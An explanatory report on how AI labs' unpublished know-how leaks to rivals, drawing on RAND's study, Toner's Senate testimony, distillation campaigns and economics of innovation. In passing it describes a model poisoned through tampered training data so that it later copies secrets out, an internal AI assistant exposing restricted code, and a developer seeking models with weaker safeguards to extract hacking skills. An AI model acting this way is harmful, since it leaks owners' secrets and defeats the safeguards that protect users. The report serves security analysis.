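# Information security incentives and the spread of proprietary know-how between AI labs

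## What know-how do AI labs try to keep secret?

Know-how is the unpublished techniques, designs and practical knowledge that make AI models better or cheaper to build. Frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable models, spend heavily to discover it. The best-known American ones are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They publish some of what they learn and keep much of the rest secret. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the work of more than 100 independent experts, found that a few developers are very open about their methods, but that outsiders know little about how most advanced models are developed. The report accepts that some of this secrecy is necessary to protect trade secrets.

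Secrecy costs money, can slow research, and does not always work. When a technique leaks, other labs can use it without having paid to discover it, and the lab that developed it loses part of its lead. Economists call a benefit that reaches people who did not pay for it a spillover. Spillovers raise the question of whether a lab will protect its know-how enough if rivals gain from what it fails to protect.

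### How labs make a frontier model

A modern AI model is a neural network, which consists of layers of simple processing units joined by connections. Each connection has a weight, a number that sets its strength. During training, a program repeatedly runs the network on examples, measures its errors and adjusts the weights to reduce them. The resulting file of weights is the finished model.

*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a study from the American research organisation RAND, groups AI labs' know-how by the stage at which it is used: pretraining, post-training, or running the finished model.

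Pretraining comes first and usually takes the most data and computing power. Developers collect and clean huge amounts of data, such as text and images, then train the network on it for weeks or months, using tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The result is a base model, which has broad knowledge but still needs refining. Know-how at this stage includes the layout of the network, methods for keeping training stable, and rules for dividing up the computing budget. One such rule is compute-optimal training. The computation *C* that a training run needs grows roughly in proportion to *N* × *D*, where *N* is the number of weights and *D* is the amount of text. With *C* fixed, a developer who doubles the size of the model must halve the text. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind, a lab owned by Google, found that developers had been making their models too large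 and training them on too little text. A lab that had known this and kept it secret could have trained a better model than its competitors on the same chips.

In post-training, developers turn the base model into something people can use. This stage needs less computation than pretraining but much more human labour. The best-known technique is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of the model's answers and choose the one they prefer. Developers train a second model to predict those preferences, then adjust the main model by trial and error so that its answers score well with the second. Such methods can greatly improve a model's abilities without the expense of repeating pretraining.

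The last stage is deployment, when the lab combines the model with other software, such as a chat interface and filters for harmful content, and runs it for customers. Know-how at this stage makes the model faster and cheaper to run, or improves its output. One example is speculative decoding. A large language model normally produces text one small piece at a time, and each piece requires a full pass through the network. With speculative decoding, a small, fast model drafts the next several pieces and the large model checks them together in a single pass, so the customer gets the text sooner when the draft is accepted.

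All three techniques can serve as examples because they are public today. The groups also overlap. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, for example, list distillation (training one model on the outputs of another) as both a training method and a way to cut the cost of deployment.

According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, improvements through 2025 came increasingly from post-training and from extra computation at the time of use, whereas earlier gains came mostly from larger pretraining runs. This shift affects who can profit from a leak. A better pretraining method is most useful to someone who can afford a very large training run, but many post-training and deployment methods are cheap to apply. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that a small team, or even one person, could use these methods to strengthen a base model that is already free to download.

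### What counts as know-how

The RAND study uses the term "algorithmic insight" for what other writers call an algorithmic secret. The term covers any novel technique, method or piece of design knowledge that materially improves an AI system's performance, efficiency or ease of deployment, and it includes both the idea and its working implementation. It excludes general knowledge of the field, so backpropagation, the standard procedure for working out how to adjust each weight, does not count unless a lab has built it into a proprietary implementation. The definition also leaves out model weights, raw datasets and computing power.

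Helen Toner's *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (2026) divides the trade secrets of frontier AI into the models themselves and the three inputs for making them: algorithms, data and hardware. Toner leads a policy research centre at Georgetown University and once sat on OpenAI's board. The algorithmic secrets are network designs, training "recipes" (the sequence of steps in a training run), small pieces of practical knowledge and new research ideas. The training data runs to trillions of words and includes carefully written examples and human ratings of AI answers. The most sensitive hardware secrets are chip designs, which are of limited use to a thief without access to a leading-edge factory. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, operates nearly all of those factories.

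In practice, know-how overlaps with data and model weights. Under RAND's definition, a dataset is not know-how, but a new method of cleaning data at scale is. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) points to evidence that the way developers select pretraining data greatly affects what a system can do and how it tends to behave. A lab whose selection method leaked could therefore lose something valuable even if none of its data were stolen. Someone who holds a model's weights can also work out some of the techniques behind the model.

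### Why a thief might prefer know-how to a finished model

Toner estimates that the weights of a leading model fill a file of several terabytes. Copying that much data out of a company unnoticed is difficult but possible, and a thief who manages it can run the model immediately and modify it freely, without the expert team, months of research and tens or hundreds of millions of dollars needed to train it. For these reasons, Toner notes, people in the field broadly regard weights as the property that most needs protecting. But the thief gets only one model, and the lab that trained it is already working on the next.

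Know-how is of no immediate use but may be useful for years. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of RLHF. If a rival had obtained the core of the technique before Paul Christiano and colleagues described it publicly in 2017, it would have had no new model to run, but it could have made every language model it trained from then on much more usable. That advantage would have compounded from each generation to the next.

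The party that stands to gain most from stolen know-how is usually another well-equipped lab. Suppose a stolen technique cuts the cost of a training run by a fifth. A lab planning three runs at $500 million each would save $300 million, while a thief with no chips and no plans to train anything would save nothing. Economists use the term "complementary assets" for the other things a firm needs to profit from an idea. In AI, these are mainly computing power, data and skilled engineers. A thief without them can still sell the secret to someone who has them, or use it to close one particular gap.

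The RAND study argues that some insights are, in certain respects, more strategically valuable than any single model. It bases this claim on how know-how works and does not try to measure the losses from a given theft. The claim conflicts less than it seems to with the usual view that weights matter most. A criminal group or government that wants a capable model this month would do best to steal weights, while a company that means to compete for the next five years has more use for the methods.

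### What makes a secret easy or hard to keep

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe each piece of know-how by six properties. Four of them (size, access, medium and observability) affect how hard the know-how is to secure. The other two, transferability and shelf life, affect how much a thief would want it.

Two cases from opposite ends of the range illustrate these properties. One is a training trick that fits in a sentence, such as a better rule for changing some setting as training proceeds. In *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, a March 2025 interview at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, Anthropic's chief executive spoke of "$100 million secrets that are a few lines of code". He was asking for government help against industrial espionage at the time and did not explain the figure, so it is best read as an order-of-magnitude estimate from an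 interested party. There is little dispute that such secrets are short. Toner, too, describes them as often a few sentences long, and perhaps only one. The other case is a lab's complete training codebase, which may run to tens of thousands of lines.

| Property | What it describes | One-sentence training trick | Large training codebase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complexity and size | How much information a thief has to carry away | A listener can memorise it | A thief has to copy files |
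| Access | How many people need it for their work | Perhaps a few researchers at first, more once it enters everyday use | Many engineers, though few of them need all of it |
| Medium | Where it resides | Memory, a chat message, a slide, a line of code | Code repositories, settings files, and the heads of the people who maintain them |
| Observability | How much outsiders can infer from the product | Often nothing | Little of the code itself, though speed and outputs may hint at the design |
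| Transferability | How easily it works on other models and machines | Often high | Lower, since much of the code suits one lab's own equipment |
| Shelf life | How long it stays valuable | Weeks or years, depending on when others find it | Mixed, since some parts age faster than others |

On size alone, the codebase looks much the safer of the two, but the other properties narrow the gap. Engineers work with the code every day, so a lab cannot tightly restrict access to it. An engineer who leaves cannot reproduce the code from memory, but may well remember which approaches worked and which wasted six months, and a competent team elsewhere could rebuild a good deal of it from that.

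A single piece of know-how also tends to be stored in several places at once. The RAND study gives the hypothetical example of Dr Chen, a data researcher at a lab with no internal restrictions. Chen asks a colleague how a secret training recipe depends on the mix of data. Chen needs only a summary, but the colleague pastes the whole recipe into a chat channel that dozens of employees can read, and Chen downloads it to a laptop. The recipe, which in the example is worth hundreds of millions of dollars in saved computation, is now in a chat log and on a laptop as well as in the team's own files, and an attacker needs to reach only one of these. The study therefore catalogues 44 routes of attack and sets out five overall levels of security, rather than prescribing one safeguard for each type of secret.

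Internal precautions cannot keep secret what outsiders can learn from the product itself. A subtle change to the training procedure may leave no trace in the product, whereas the idea of a reasoning model, which works through intermediate steps before it answers, was plain to everyone once such models were on sale. Rivals still had to work out how to train one, but they knew that the approach worked and was worth funding.

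A secret technique loses its value when something better replaces it, and its owner loses the advantage when somebody else discovers the same thing. The likelihood of independent discovery can make a theft worth surprisingly little. If a rival would have found the technique unaided in three months, stealing it gives the rival a three-month head start, and perfect security would have extended the original lab's advantage by the same three months.

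Brass-Gershovich and colleagues see no strong link between the value of a lab's secrets and their size. Their main example is the attention mechanism of the transformer, the network design behind most of today's leading models. Attention lets a model pick out the parts of its input that matter most. Participants in a workshop that RAND held in May 2025 said the core idea is compact enough to slip out in a conversation at a party, so a lab that guards only its largest files leaves ideas of this sort exposed. The evidence is the judgement of some 20 specialists, not a systematic count of secrets, but the example is convincing.

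The RAND study takes no position on which secrets deserve protection. It leaves each organisation to weigh the costs and benefits, and it treats it as unsettled whether society gains or loses when know-how spreads. A lab that decides on commercial grounds will consider the lead and the customers it could lose through a leak. It has no commercial reason to consider the research costs that a leak would save a rival, except where those savings would reduce its own sales.

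## How does know-how leak from one lab to another?

Know-how reaches rivals when researchers change jobs, when attackers break into a lab or one of its suppliers, when a lab exposes something by mistake, and when competitors copy or study a finished model's outputs. These routes differ in who ends up with the know-how, whether the lab learns of the loss, and how much spending on security helps. Better security can make a break-in much harder, but it does little to stop researchers from taking what they remember of past experiments to a new job.

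### Which attacks are possible

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list 44 routes of attack in nine categories. They took the categories and 38 of the routes from an earlier RAND study of the theft of model weights. They added six routes for know-how, mainly because people can pass on an idea in conversation or read it off a screen, which nobody can do with a file of several terabytes. Two of the six are former employees and conversations in which an outsider draws out a secret without the speaker noticing. Three involve watching or listening from outside a building, from inside it or over someone's shoulder. In the last, an attacker tampers with training data so that the resulting model later copies secrets to a less secure place.

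| Category | Routes | New for know-how | What it involves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | 3 | 0 | Making a lab's computers carry out an attacker's commands |
| Compromising credentials | 3 | 0 | Obtaining the passwords and keys of legitimate users |
| Undermining access controls | 2 | 0 | Defeating the login or encryption system itself |
| Bypassing access controls | 2 | 0 | Finding a badly configured system or a less protected copy |
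| Attacks specific to AI | 5 | 1 | Exploiting models, their training data or internal AI assistants |
| Human intelligence | 7 | 2 | Bribing, threatening, planting or questioning people |
| Access to data or networks | 9 | 2 | Watching, listening or intercepting signals |
| Physical access | 9 | 1 | Entering premises, taking devices or glancing at screens |
| Supply chain | 4 | 0 | Reaching the lab through its software, equipment or suppliers |

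Twenty specialists judged whether each of five classes of attacker could carry out each attack. Ten of them met in San Francisco for two days, and the other ten took part separately. The weakest class is a single person with limited expertise, a few days and up to $1,000. The strongest is a state operation with about 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion. The researchers combined the specialists' yes-or-no answers into scores from 1 to 5, so a high score means most of the specialists thought an attack feasible. The scores do not measure how often the attacks happen or how much know-how they yield.

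The specialists worried most about human sources, including employees who accidentally give something away in casual conversation or a conference talk. The specialists also thought even the weakest attackers could use several routes, including exposed passwords, badly configured systems, tampered open-source software and former employees. Such attacks succeed because of the defender's lapses and need little technical skill.

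Most of the specialists worked in security. Three had expertise in attacks on people, and only one had a background in AI research. A panel with more AI researchers might have ranked the routes differently, because researchers know more about which ideas spread between labs. The concern about human sources is still plausible, because researchers often change employers.

### Researchers who change employers

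Researchers often take know-how with them when they move between companies or countries, as Toner told the Senate. Keenable's *Frontier AI Researcher Moves Since 2025*, a dataset built from press reports, lists 50 moves by 48 researchers among seven frontier labs between January 2025 and August 2026. Meta gained 26 of these researchers, 14 of them from OpenAI and 10 from Google DeepMind. More than half of the moves came in June and July 2025, when Meta was assembling a new unit to work on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people.

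The true number of moves is probably much higher, because Keenable's software compiled the list from 3,562 web pages, and journalists mostly report on well-known researchers. The list also leaves out people who joined from other technology companies. According to Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem*, more than 400 former Apple employees now work at OpenAI.

The number of people who move between labs is a poor measure of how much know-how moves with them, since one well-placed person may know more than dozens of others. In 2026 Noam Shazeer, one of the inventors of the transformer, left Google for OpenAI, and the Nobel laureate John Jumper left Google DeepMind for Anthropic. Keenable records that Barret Zoph left the start-up Thinking Machines Lab for OpenAI in January 2026 and joined Google DeepMind in August, taking his experience through three competing labs in about eight months.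 Such records don't show whether anyone disclosed confidential information, and a researcher can do excellent work at a new lab without doing so.

Employees who change labs can carry some know-how in memory. In analysing the workshop, the RAND researchers treated an insight as an actionable idea that one person could explain to another in a 30-minute call. A call of that length can convey the outline of a new network design but not the exact settings of a training run, which the new employer has to work out again. The outline still shortens the list of things to try, and a lab with plenty of chips can work through that list quickly.

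Researchers who change labs often go to a rich one, because rich labs can outbid the others. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), an essay from an American research group, puts pay at around $350,000 a year for junior research scientists at OpenAI and Anthropic, and at $100,000 to $200,000 for junior researchers at China's DeepSeek. The American salaries are still about twice as high after adjusting for China's lower cost of living. The essay suggests that this is one reason why most Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there. People also move from richer labs to poorer ones, for example from OpenAI to France's Mistral AI. A lab that loses researchers usually hires some from its competitors too, so it gains know-how this way as well as leaking it.

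When a researcher moves to another company, the original lab knows what that person worked on but cannot observe what know-how they share in meetings there. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that former employees may not realise that something they know is proprietary, especially after years of using it as a routine part of their job.

Security spending only partly reduces this leak. A lab can monitor downloads to catch employees who copy files before resigning. Linwei Ding, who was convicted in January 2026, copied files this way at Google. A lab can also require confidentiality agreements, hold exit interviews, and tell leavers clearly what they may not share. It can restrict each piece of knowledge to the people and systems that need it (compartmentalisation), so that each leaver knows less. But leavers still remember what they learned, and compartmentalisation can slow research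 by keeping useful information from colleagues.

Paying people to stay may protect a secret better than another security tool, but this has limits. Axios reports that several of Meta's expensive recruits soon left, some for OpenAI, and that researchers also care about access to computing power and who decides what a lab builds. A lab short of chips may therefore lose people and their know-how, however well it pays.

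### Conversations and screens

Researchers can pass on know-how without changing employers. They meet at conferences, share houses and friends, and come from an academic culture that rewards open discussion. A rival, or someone working for a foreign intelligence service, can exploit this by asking questions that sound like ordinary professional curiosity. Know-how can also leak in job interviews. Apple is suing OpenAI, claiming that OpenAI used Apple's internal code names to get confidential information out of applicants.

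A lab will rarely find out that someone gave away a secret over dinner, because the conversation leaves no log and the person who let it slip may not remember doing so. Reading someone's laptop screen on a train leaves no log either. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite a 2016 experiment at 46 companies in eight countries, in which hired testers tried to collect sensitive information just by looking around. They succeeded in 91% of attempts, and about half took less than 15 minutes. These were ordinary companies ten years ago, so the figures do not apply directly to today's AI labs, but they suggest that the method needs little skill.

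Some remedies are inexpensive, such as training staff to recognise probing questions, giving them clear rules about which topics are confidential, and supplying privacy screens for laptops. But at RAND's highest levels of protection, a lab also restricts where its researchers travel and whom they talk to, and people who came to AI from universities may not want to work under those conditions.

### Break-ins

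In 2023 an attacker got into OpenAI's internal communication channels and took information about how the company develops its technology. Toner counts this as a theft of algorithmic secrets. Employees explain their work to one another in chat messages, which are often clearer than the code, so a thief who reads them can acquire know-how without reaching the better-protected systems that hold the models.

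Toner names no rival that obtained or used the information. The public learned of the break-in only in July 2024, when the *New York Times* reported it. Other cases are hard to count because an intruder who copies messages leaves the originals in place, so a lab may never notice, and a lab that does notice has commercial reasons to keep quiet. The small number of known break-ins is therefore weak evidence that break-ins are rare.

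A government that stole a training recipe could pass it to a domestic company with the chips and engineers to apply it. The lab that developed the recipe would find this hard to prove, since the company could have discovered the same technique itself.

Security spending most directly affects leaks through hacking. Prompt software updates, strong login checks and restrictions on who can read which channel make a break-in harder and limit what an intruder finds. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues argue that such conventional measures matter more for know-how than for weights, which a lab can keep on a few guarded servers. These measures are less effective against the strongest attackers. A foreign intelligence agency can combine hacking with bribery, hidden microphones and tampered equipment, and if one method fails it can try another.

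### Suppliers

A lab's secrets also pass through other companies. Cloud providers store its code, messaging services carry its discussions, and contractors write and grade its training examples. Each of these companies has its own staff and weak points.

In early April 2026, hackers took four terabytes of data from Mercor, an American company that supplies training data to leading AI labs. Later that month, Toner told the Senate that much of the data could probably help train advanced models. Such data can also reveal know-how, because the tasks a lab orders show which skills it is trying to teach, and the instructions for graders show what it considers a good answer. Toner did not identify any AI developer that had obtained the data or trained on it.

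If a rival did get hold of a lab's expert-written training data, using it would take less effort than using a stolen idea. The questions and answers can go more or less straight into post-training, while a new training method may need months of experiments before it works on another lab's machines.

When a supplier is breached, a lab that uses it usually hears from the supplier or the press, and may have trouble working out which of its own material was in the stolen files. The lab can reduce the risk by checking a supplier's security before signing a contract, sending only what the work requires, and dividing sensitive projects among several firms, but it cannot run the supplier's defences. It also has less incentive to pay for better security at a supplier that serves the whole industry, because its competitors would get much of the benefit.

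Know-how can leak through a shared supplier without any crime. A contractor that spends a year writing coding problems for one lab learns what makes a problem useful for training. It can then do better work for the next customer, even if it never hands over a file. Researchers who change labs spread know-how in a similar way, but a contractor can work for both labs at once.

### Accidents

Labs sometimes publish know-how by mistake. In 2026, for example, Anthropic exposed the source code of Claude Code, its programming assistant. Claude Code runs on the customer's computer and connects to an AI model over the internet, so its source code contains deployment know-how, such as how the program gives the model context, lets it use tools and checks what it does. The code doesn't include the model's weights or the methods Anthropic used to train them.

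RAND's definition of know-how includes this surrounding software, which engineers often call scaffolding or a harness. It can improve a model's performance considerably, and a small company can apply the lessons without training a model. A thief may keep a stolen secret or sell it to one buyer, but anyone, including every competitor, can read code that has become public. The lab soon finds out that the code is public, but not who has learned from it. Use of the leaked ideas is very hard to prove, because a rival can study a copy without touching the lab's systems and then write its own version.

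Accidental disclosure is common outside AI. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite a finding that in more than 11% of reported American data breaches, the organisation itself accidentally disclosed the data. Many preventive measures are inexpensive, such as automated checks on every software release, approval of each release by a second person, and regular searches for files that are open to the internet.

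A newer kind of accident involves a lab's own AI tools. An assistant that can search the whole codebase may include restricted code in its answer to an employee who isn't allowed to see it. The secret stays inside the company, but it reaches another person and another laptop. Someone who gains access to the assistant can also use it to search for secrets. Labs can prevent this by giving the assistant the same permissions as the employee using it, although this makes the assistant less helpful.

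### Distillation

In distillation, a developer trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. Google researchers introduced the best-known version in 2015 for image and speech recognition. With language models, the method works as follows. At each step, a language model assigns a probability to every token, or small piece of text, that could come next. In the original form of distillation, the student sees all of these probabilities. The training program adjusts the student to make the following quantity as small as possible:

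*L* = −Σ *p*(*w*) log *q*(*w*)

Here *p*(*w*) is the teacher's probability for the token *w*, *q*(*w*) is the student's, and the sum runs over all possible tokens. *L* is smallest when the student's probabilities match the teacher's. Suppose the text so far is "The capital of Australia is", and the teacher gives "Canberra" 90% and "Sydney" 6%. The student learns that Canberra is the right answer and that Sydney is a more reasonable mistake than Paris.

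A competitor that uses a commercial model usually sees only the finished text, but it can still train a student on that text as though an expert had written it. For each token the teacher chose, the sum then shrinks to a single term, −log *q*(*w*). The student gets less information per token, but the competitor can compensate by collecting more text. It sends the teacher many questions on the skills it wants, discards the poor answers and trains the student on the rest. It can also have the teacher grade the student's own attempts, which replaces some of the human judgement that post-training otherwise needs.

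Labs routinely distil their own large models into small, cheap ones, and academics use the technique in research. The dispute is about companies that breach a competitor's terms of service by distilling its model to build a rival product.

#### What distillation transfers

Distillation can transfer a good deal of ability. According to Epoch AI, DeepSeek distilled its reasoning model R1 into several smaller models using about 800,000 examples, or some 4 billion tokens. A distilled model with 32 billion weights scored 72.6% on AIME, a mathematics competition, where R1 scored 79.8%. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, it scored 62.1% against R1's 71.5%. Smaller models retained less of R1's ability. One with 1.5 billion weights scored 28.9% on AIME and 33.8% on GPQA.

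These tests cover narrow skills, and a student can do well on them without the teacher's wider knowledge. Epoch AI adds that imitation probably cannot teach a model to reason well in many different settings. For that, a developer also needs large-scale reinforcement learning, in which the model learns by trial and error, and has to build the software and practice tasks itself.

Toner stresses that distillation only lets a developer speed up or skip some stages of training, and that it cannot steal a model wholesale. The developer does not get the teacher model's weights. Distillation also transfers the results of know-how more than the know-how itself. The teacher's answers show how well it solves problems, but they do not contain the network design, the mix of training data or the sequence of steps that made it good at solving them. A rival that relies on answers has to collect new ones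 when the originating lab releases a better model.

#### How much distillation the labs have found

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) attributes more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models, made through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, to three Chinese developers. It attributes over 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. The campaigns concentrated on reasoning, coding and the use of software tools. According to Anthropic, when it released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

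Anthropic reported much larger numbers seven months later. Its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes further campaigns by seven China-based labs. The company attributes over 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026 to Alibaba, over 23 million in the same months to Moonshot, and over 12.1 million in 14 days of July to DeepSeek. Anthropic had earlier told American lawmakers, in a letter described by the security publication Lawfare, that Alibaba's total was 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June. The two Alibaba figures cover different periods, so they do not contradict each other, but they suggest how fast a campaign can grow.

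Anthropic has good evidence about who sent the requests, though outsiders cannot check it. The company could trace requests through network addresses, account data and, in some cases, information from other companies that had seen the same activity. It linked some of DeepSeek's accounts to individual researchers. It is harder for Anthropic to observe what the recipients did with the answers, or how much their models improved as a result. Anthropic also has an interest in the matter, since it competes with these firms and favours restrictions on the sale of advanced chips to China.

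None of the three companies accused in February had replied publicly when TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation* appeared. The American government made similar accusations in September, and ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation ahead of planned talks* (2026) reports that DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai did not immediately respond. China's foreign ministry dismissed the accusations as unfounded. The commerce ministry called distillation a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, including American ones, according to Chen and Li's *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (2026) in the state-run *Global Times*. That description of the technique is accurate, but it does not answer the claim that the companies used fraudulent accounts to get around access restrictions.

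#### How much distillation matters

In her April testimony, Toner said that the public evidence did not show how much distillation had contributed to Chinese AI. She thought it helped somewhat but was unlikely to be the main reason Chinese labs stay close behind American ones. In September, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) took a much stronger view in a joint advisory, naming six Chinese companies and describing distillation as the core of the companies' development strategy.

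The agencies based this conclusion on the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. Those facts show that the companies valued distillation enough to spend money and effort on it, but not how good their models would have been without it. A direct test would compare two versions of the same model, one trained with the copied outputs and one without, and only the companies could run that test on their own products.

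Some indirect evidence supports the view that the companies gained something substantial from distillation. Anthropic says that in its own experiments, distillation brought significant gains in coding, reasoning and tool use with fewer exchanges than the campaigns collected. Epoch AI estimates that MiniMax could have gathered about 100 billion tokens from Claude, roughly 25 times as many as DeepSeek used to distil R1. But as Toner points out, Chinese labs also have capable researchers and other sources of know-how.

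#### Whether a lab can stop it

Distillation is more visible to the victim than most other leaks, because every request passes through the victim's computers. A single request looks harmless, so the lab has to recognise a pattern, such as thousands of similar questions from accounts that share a payment method. Attackers try to hide that pattern by spreading their requests over many accounts and mixing them with ordinary customers' traffic. Anthropic found one reseller network that controlled more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once.

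Labs don't detect all of the traffic. Some resellers save their customers' conversations with American models and sell the transcripts to developers. The original conversation may have been a normal one with a genuine user. To stop this, a lab would have to control what customers do with answers they have already received.

A lab can spend money on detection, check customers' identities more strictly, and withhold the model's full written reasoning, which is especially useful for training. These measures have some effect, but in one case protection at one lab moved some of the copying to a competitor. According to Anthropic, the Chinese developer Zhipu (known abroad as Z.ai) tried to copy the hacking skills of Claude Fable, a model with particularly strong safeguards against such use. Zhipu gave up and turned to an older Claude model and another American lab's leading model, because its staff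 thought these had weaker safeguards.

Banning accounts has a short-lived effect. When Anthropic closed nearly 5,000 accounts that it had linked to Alibaba, the traffic soon shifted to a second group of accounts. Toner notes that stricter checks also reduce sales because they block or annoy some legitimate customers. A lab could end distillation by outsiders if it stopped selling access to its best model, but it would lose the income from that model. For this reason, the labs have also begun to share information about distillation campaigns.

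### What rivals learn from public products

Competitors can learn from a product without copying its outputs. At a minimum, they can learn that the approach works. Epoch AI compares this to the four-minute mile, a barrier that other runners broke soon after the first runner did.

The main recent example of know-how spreading between AI labs is OpenAI's o1, the first widely known reasoning model, which OpenAI announced in September 2024 without publishing the training method. Several other labs released reasoning models within months, and some of these models took several times less computation to train. The labs may have worked out the method by studying o1, but researchers were also changing jobs in those months, some labs had probably started similar projects earlier, and others may have trained on OpenAI's outputs. Outsiders can rarely tell how much each of these contributed.

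In late 2020 Google DeepMind presented AlphaFold 2, a system that predicts the three-dimensional shape of proteins, but released only a general description of its design. A small academic team built its own system, RoseTTAFold, in about seven months. The team knew the broad structure of DeepMind's network but not the detailed design or training methods, which DeepMind published the day RoseTTAFold appeared. On one measure of accuracy, RoseTTAFold scored about 80% and AlphaFold 2 about 90%. The public description was enough for the academics to reach most of AlphaFold 2's accuracy, and the remaining gap roughly indicates how much DeepMind's unpublished know-how added.

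Outsiders can also sometimes recover technical details. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues mention researchers who used ordinary paid access to OpenAI models to extract part of the models' weights, specifically the table of numbers that links tokens to the network's internal calculations. Experts disagree about how much further such methods could go.

Everyone with access to a product can study it, so this route helps all competitors at once, though those with enough chips and engineers gain the most. The originating lab knows this is happening but can do very little to prevent it through security. It can instead describe its methods less fully, hide some of the model's workings, or delay the release. If it delays, another lab may release something similar first and take the customers.

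## When know-how leaks, do rivals gain more than the originating lab loses?

A rival may gain more or less from leaked know-how than the originating lab loses, depending mainly on whether the two labs compete for the same customers and how large an advantage the know-how gave its owner. If they sell to different customers, the rival gains and the originating lab may lose nothing. If they sell to the same customers, a leak tends to help the rival more than it hurts the originating lab when the improvement is small, and to hurt the originating lab more when the improvement is very large.

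Economists study such questions as problems of appropriability, which is how much of an innovation's value the innovator captures. Much of their evidence comes from American manufacturing in the 1980s and 1990s, so it is a better guide to how leaks work than to how much AI labs lose from them.

### Why knowledge is hard to sell and easy to lose

Two economists at RAND set out the basic argument around 1960. Richard Nelson's *The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research* (1959) dealt with research not aimed at a particular product. Such research makes later inventions possible, but nobody can predict which ones or who will make them, so a firm that pays for it collects only part of the benefit. A profit-seeking laboratory spends on basic research until the last dollar earns it just a dollar in return. If outsiders benefit too, that last dollar is worth more than a dollar to society. Nelson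 concluded that society should spend more on basic research, provided that universities and other non-profit laboratories can do it as cheaply as firms. Much later, in *Reflections on "The Simple Economics of Basic Research"*, Nelson thought many of these points had held up, but one had not entirely, because people had managed to patent some results of basic research.

Arrow's *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962) extended the argument to invention in general. Knowledge can cost a great deal to discover and almost nothing to pass on, and one firm's use of an idea doesn't leave less of it for others. Once the knowledge exists, it is therefore efficient to let anyone use it for the cost of transmitting it. But a firm that expects to give its discoveries away has no commercial reason to pay for research. If it charges for them or keeps them secret, it earns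 a return, but others use the knowledge less than they could.

A lab would find it difficult to avoid this conflict by selling its know-how to competitors, for reasons Arrow explained. A buyer cannot judge what a secret is worth until it hears the secret, and by then it has no need to pay. Any buyer can also pass the information on at little cost, which destroys the seller's monopoly. The law helps only partly, because it is hard to define a piece of information precisely enough to distinguish it from similar ones. Arrow also noted that using knowledge productively reveals some of it, and that employees spread it when they change firms.

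Arrow expected private firms to spend too little on research because research is risky, the firm captures only part of the value, and knowledge can be used for any volume of production at no further cost. He expected the shortfall to be largest in basic research, which is used mainly as an input to other research. For example, a firm might discover that some metal resists high heat, and a second inventor might then test related metals. The second inventor has used the first discovery and in principle owes something for it, but no patent system could track contributions in that much detail.

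This argument requires only that outsiders gain something they have not paid for. It does not establish how much of their gain is a loss to the inventor.

### How firms protect new technology, and for how long

For *How Rapidly Does New Industrial Technology Leak Out?* (1985), the economist Edwin Mansfield collected data from 100 American firms. Rivals generally learned within about 12 to 18 months that a firm had decided to develop a new product or process. They generally had detailed information within about a year on how a new product or process worked.

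A rival that has the information still needs time and money to use it. In the Yale survey, 650 senior research managers in 130 lines of manufacturing estimated how long a competitor would need to duplicate various kinds of innovation, and at what cost (Levin, Klevorick and colleagues, 1987, *Appropriating the Returns from Industrial Research and Development*). For a major new process without a patent, the typical answer was one to three years in 84 of 129 industries. In 110 of 127 industries, the typical manager thought that duplicating such a process would cost more than half as much as the original research. Managers thought ordinary improvements were easier to duplicate, and in 74 of 129 industries they typically estimated that a competitor could duplicate a typical unpatented process within a year.

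These estimates suggest an upper limit on what a leak can save a rival. A stolen idea saves much less if it still takes a year of engineering to apply.

The managers also rated methods of protecting an innovation on a scale from 1 (not at all effective) to 7 (very effective). For new processes, they gave lead time, the advantage of being first, an average of 5.11, secrecy 4.31, and patents to prevent copying 3.52. For new products, they rated patents (4.33) above secrecy (3.57). Levin and colleagues suggest the order changed because a firm can hide what happens inside its factory but wants customers to see its products. AI training methods are like factory processes in that a lab can hide them.

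In the 1994 Carnegie Mellon survey, Cohen, Nelson and Walsh put similar questions to 3,240 industrial research laboratories and received 1,478 replies (*Protecting Their Intellectual Assets*, 2000). Managers estimated the percentage of their recent innovations that each method had effectively protected, rather than using a scale.

| Method of protection | New products | New processes |
|---|---|---|
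| Lead time | 52.8% | 38.4% |
| Secrecy | 51.0% | 50.6% |
| Manufacturing facilities and skills | 45.6% | 43.0% |
| Sales and service | 42.7% | 30.7% |
| Patents | 34.8% | 23.3% |
| Other legal methods | 20.7% | 15.4% |

The columns add up to far more than 100% because firms often combine methods. For example, a firm may keep an invention secret until launch and then rely on its head start and sales force.

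Secrecy seems to have become much more important between the two surveys. Cohen and colleagues compared the 33 industries that appeared in both, using only large firms from their own sample. For new products, secrecy ranked first or second in none of these industries in the Yale survey and in 24 of them in 1994. The size of the change is uncertain because the surveys used different questions, and Cohen and colleagues could not explain it. Managers said they avoided patents partly because patents must disclose the invention and competitors can often design around them. One manager at a communications-equipment company added that secrecy is cheap.

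That remark fits a factory with stable staff better than an AI lab. Across the whole Yale survey, managers rated hiring a rival's researchers a middling 4.02 as a way to learn about its processes. But in a group of 43 industries, they rated hiring 5.1, higher than any other method, followed by conversations with the rival's employees at 4.8. AI probably belongs with these industries, because its researchers often move between labs.

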